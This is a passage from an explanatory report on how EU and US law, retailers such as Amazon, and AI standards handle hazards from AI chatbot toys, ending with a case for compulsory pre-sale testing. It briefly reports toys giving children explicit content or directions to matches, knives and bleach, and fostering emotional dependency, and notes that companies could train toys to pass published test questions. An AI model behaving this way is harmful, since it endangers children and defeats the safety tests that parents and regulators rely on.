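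The high-risk duties do not apply to a bear on sale this Christmas, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bans on manipulation and exploitation stayed in force, and National Law Review warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause.

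| EU duty to look for hazards | Products | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk analysis | Consumer goods in general | 13 December 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | AI in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 9 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some toys | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) |
| New toy safety assessment | Toys for children under 14 | 1 August 2030 |

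Machinery, including robot lawnmowers, is now an exception. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, rules for AI in machines will come mainly through machinery law, an arrangement that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as a sectoral approach.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required model developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Toy makers often lack this information. Developers of the most powerful models can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. That should make someone responsible for each large hazard, but the code concerns "systemic" risks, which are far larger than the risk of a toy giving bad advice.

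### Who pays when a product hurts someone

A maker can lose a lawsuit over a poor risk analysis even if no inspector ever read it. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that Europe has had rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A toy bear that entered the market in November 2026 would stay under the old rules, even if a family bought it at Christmas.

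The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. The revised directive makes three changes that matter for AI.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside a toy or on a remote server. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the product's maker, so a family might claim against both the toy company and the company that trained the toy's AI model. Each company therefore has a reason to look for the hazard instead of assuming the other has.

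Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software or an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

The directive also makes hidden defects easier to prove. Suppose a child eats some pills after talking to the bear, and the only record of the conversation is on the company's server. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which might include the conversation, the test results and the hazard log. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the bear was defective. If it complies but the family still faces excessive difficulty in proving its case because the technology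 is so complex, the family only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes that it exists, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

Keeping a hazard log is safer for a company than not keeping one, even though the log would show what the company knew. A maker can sometimes escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered when the product was on the market, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company itself knew. A company that never looked for hazards therefore can't use its ignorance as a defence, and it has no test results to rebut a presumption.

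The directive still covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It probably gives no claim to a teenager who has gradually stopped seeing friends but has no diagnosis, or to a family whose private conversations leaked without further damage.

### The argument over more liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims against companies easier, including claims over harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member from Malta, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak,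 a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies with the makers of exploding phone chargers, saying that nobody calls those makers innovative.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that parts of it are not yet in force. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is weaker from someone who helped delay those parts. Even once they apply, the Act's high-risk duties will not cover most companion apps.

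From 9 December, the revised directive treats a defective AI product much like a defective phone charger, so the charger is also a poor example for the other side. New rules would matter more for people who suffer unfair treatment or privacy violations from a product, but no injury.

### What American regulators can do

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order or negotiate recalls, and companies must tell it promptly about defects that could seriously hurt people. CPSC staff wrote in 2021 that no statute directed the agency to regulate AI as such, but that it had authority over consumer products that contain AI.

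In the United States, toys for children aged 12 and under already need independent laboratory tests before sale. The laboratory checks for hazards such as small parts, sharp edges and lead. It could find that a talking teddy bear's eye comes off, but it doesn't have to check whether the bear will tell a child where to find matches. The Consumer Product Safety Act also concerns physical "articles" and risks of death, injury and illness, so it is poorly suited to apps or to harms such as a child's distress.

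The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of app makers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC also enforces the law protecting the online privacy of children under 13.

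Neither power amounts to a general duty to search for hazards. Advertising law comes close, but only for companies that make factual claims, because they need a reasonable basis for those claims before making them. A toy maker that promises "safe roleplay" for three-year-olds should therefore have evidence of safety when the advertisement appears.

The FTC has used a separate power to demand information from companies for an inquiry into AI companions. In their March 2026 letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office, the senators supported the inquiry and urged the agency to act against unfair or deceptive toy sellers. They noted that sellers often claimed educational benefits for young children without evidence. Such an inquiry can expose poor testing but doesn't by itself stop a product from being sold.

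### The bans in California and New York

California chose to ban sales of AI chatbot toys rather than require the toys to pass a test. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026) forbids anyone to make a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", sell one, or offer one to a retailer. New York enacted a similar law in November, and Giella gives the start dates of both bans.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
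| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Length | Four years, to 1 January 2031 | Five years |
| Toys intended for | Children under 16 | Children aged 12 and under |

In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, sellers face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas", according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). Both bans begin after the Christmas shopping season.

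California's ban defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The redesigned bear that plays stories checked by an editor would probably remain legal, because it doesn't converse. A toy that forgets each exchange might also be legal, even if it tells a child where to find knives. An ordinary smart speaker is exempt as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

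A false age label is less likely to help a company avoid the law. The law covers any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, so a court could disregard a 16+ label if the product's advertising showed four-year-olds.

Senator Steve Padilla's office argued for the ban in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, saying that chatbot toys had flooded the market without adequate safeguards. The California State Assembly's analysis lists the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics among the ban's supporters and the Civil Justice Association of California among its opponents. One drawback is that the ban treats a company that has spent a year testing its toy the same as one that has done nothing. Even with better hazard identification, companies will not be able to sell conversational toys in Californian shops during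 the ban's four years.

For chatbots outside toys, California requires developers to look for hazards. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state passed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to carry out and publish yearly child-safety risk assessments and submit their products to independent audits. The law was part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). New York's October law instead forbids particular behaviour towards users under 18, such as pretending to be human or building emotional dependency, with penalties of up to $25,000. It doesn't require companies to test for that behaviour, but it may encourage them to, because they can't otherwise be confident that they comply.

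### The White House accord

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report from that December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

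Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will presumably check them. An auditor could still help consumers, for instance by checking whether a poor result on emotional reliance can block a launch in practice. But none of the six companies makes toys, so nobody will audit the bear's filter, persona or bedtime timer under the accord.

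### Amazon's approval scheme

Retailers can act faster than legislators because they can stop selling a product without a new law. In November 2026, more than 150 child-advocacy groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys. On 2 December, Amazon said it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands and now required sellers to get approval in advance. The American nonprofit Fairplay, which co-led the campaign, reported that Amazon had removed toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and others. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* adds that Amazon will not sell these toys in California once the state's ban begins.

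Little is known about how a brand gets approval. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, lists four requirements:

- The toy must offer an experience suitable for children.
- The seller must follow privacy laws.
- The seller must get parental consent where the law requires it.
- Parents must be able to control their child's activity and data.

Three of the four requirements concern privacy and parental control. Only the first covers what the toy says, and Amazon has not publicly explained how it judges suitability. A useful explanation would include who does the testing, how long the conversations last, how many bad answers lead to rejection, and whether a brand has to apply again when it changes the model. Kumma became explicit after about ten minutes of conversation, so it could have passed a five-minute demonstration as "suitable for children".

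Rachel Franz of Fairplay wants Amazon to make the approval process transparent and to involve experts on children's development. She also told Giella that a few toys had slipped through. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026), a television station found that new listings appeared as Amazon removed old ones. Some seemed aimed at children but were in categories for adults, which may let sellers avoid the extra checks. Amazon can fail to apply even strict criteria for children's toys if it relies on sellers to say which products are for children.

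The removals also seem to depend more on a brand's approval status than on its test results. Miko lost its listings even though PIRG had found that its robot had improved since 2025. This may be a sensible precaution while Amazon works out its criteria, but a company that has just fixed its toy learns little from a removal about what else to fix.

Other shops' policies differ. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that eBay and other retailers had yet to follow Amazon. A toy that one shop rejects can still reach a child through another. Amazon was also slow at first. When three other chains agreed to remove the Contixo cat in November, Tangermann found that Amazon was still selling it.

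### What the main standards require

A company can also adopt a published standard, either because a customer insists on one or because it wants a method to follow. Three standards are common in AI, and their requirements differ.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must have a repeatable process for assessing AI risks and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The standard doesn't specify how many conversations to test or how many dangerous answers to allow.

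ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) advises organisations managing AI risk to identify what could be affected, where risks come from, which events could occur and what the consequences would be. It also lists typical sources of risk, such as poor training data. It follows a general risk management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A toy company's objectives might include sales and reputation as well as children's safety, so a team could follow the guidance carefully and still pay more attention to a late delivery than to a toy that frightens a child. ISO/IEC's product safety guidance avoids this problem because it defines risk in terms of harm.

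The American standards institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Hazard identification belongs mostly to "map", in which a team describes the setting, the users and the possible effects on people, including risks from other companies' software and data. A bear maker that followed this step would examine the model it rents. A 2024 companion document on generative AI includes over-reliance on these systems and emotional attachment to them among the risks. But the framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same bear.

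Conforming to any of these standards is some evidence that a company has looked for hazards in an organised way, but it doesn't show that a particular product is safe. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, record that its bear misses two emergencies in a hundred, accept that risk and sell it. A certificate also isn't reliable evidence about next month's model unless somebody assesses the change.

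Product standards can show more because they apply to the toy itself, but only within their scope. Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* reproduces an article under which a toy that meets official European standards is presumed to meet legal requirements only "to the extent that those requirements are covered by those standards". Meeting a standard for small parts therefore doesn't show that a toy's conversation is safe. Miko advertises a certificate of compliance with American children's privacy rules, which is useful to parents who worry about recordings but doesn't show whether the robot gives good advice about matches.

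### Should tests before sale be compulsory?

The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay want AI toys withdrawn from sale until somebody proves them safe. J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British organisation, told Giella that the proof should be independent. No maker could prove a toy completely safe, because even passing every test can only put an upper limit on how often the toy fails. A workable law would have to specify that limit, the situations to test and who does the testing.

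There is a good case for such a law. Parents can't hold hundreds of conversations with a toy in a shop, and a careful company now pays for tests that a careless competitor skips. PIRG found serious faults in toys within an hour, so even a fairly cheap test would have kept some of them off the market. Toys must already be tested for lead and loose parts, and there seems to be little reason to exempt their conversation, which can lead a child to look for bleach.

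Opponents of regulation worry about cost and lost benefits. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that a ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage innovation and investment. Requiring a test would restrict companies less than a ban, but it could still keep small companies out of the market. If an evaluation cost $40,000, it would add $2 to the price of each toy bear for a company that made 20,000, and $40 for one that made only 1,000. Repeating the full evaluation after each of four model changes a year would add $160,000 annually. Regulators could reduce this cost by requiring a shorter test for small changes, though someone would have to decide which changes count as small.

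The quality of the tests is a more serious problem. No test before sale can reproduce two years of a child's attachment to a toy bear. Companies could also train their toys to pass a published list of questions, and parents might trust the resulting label more than they should. These are reasons to keep some questions secret, include long conversations and state on the label what the test covered. But they don't justify selling toys without independent testing, because the same hazards would exist without the label.

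Compulsory testing seems justified for toys that hold open-ended conversations with young children, because the users are easy to describe, the worst injuries are severe, and testers can quickly provoke many of the known faults. The case is weaker for a general chatbot, which serves almost everyone and may change every few weeks. Regular published assessments with independent audits, as in California's September law, are probably more practical for general chatbots.

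Padilla has described the toy ban as a pause that gives the state time to get protections right, but the law doesn't require any agency to develop a test for these toys. If nobody has developed one when the ban expires on 1 January 2031, shops will have no better way to tell a safe talking toy from a dangerous one than they have now.
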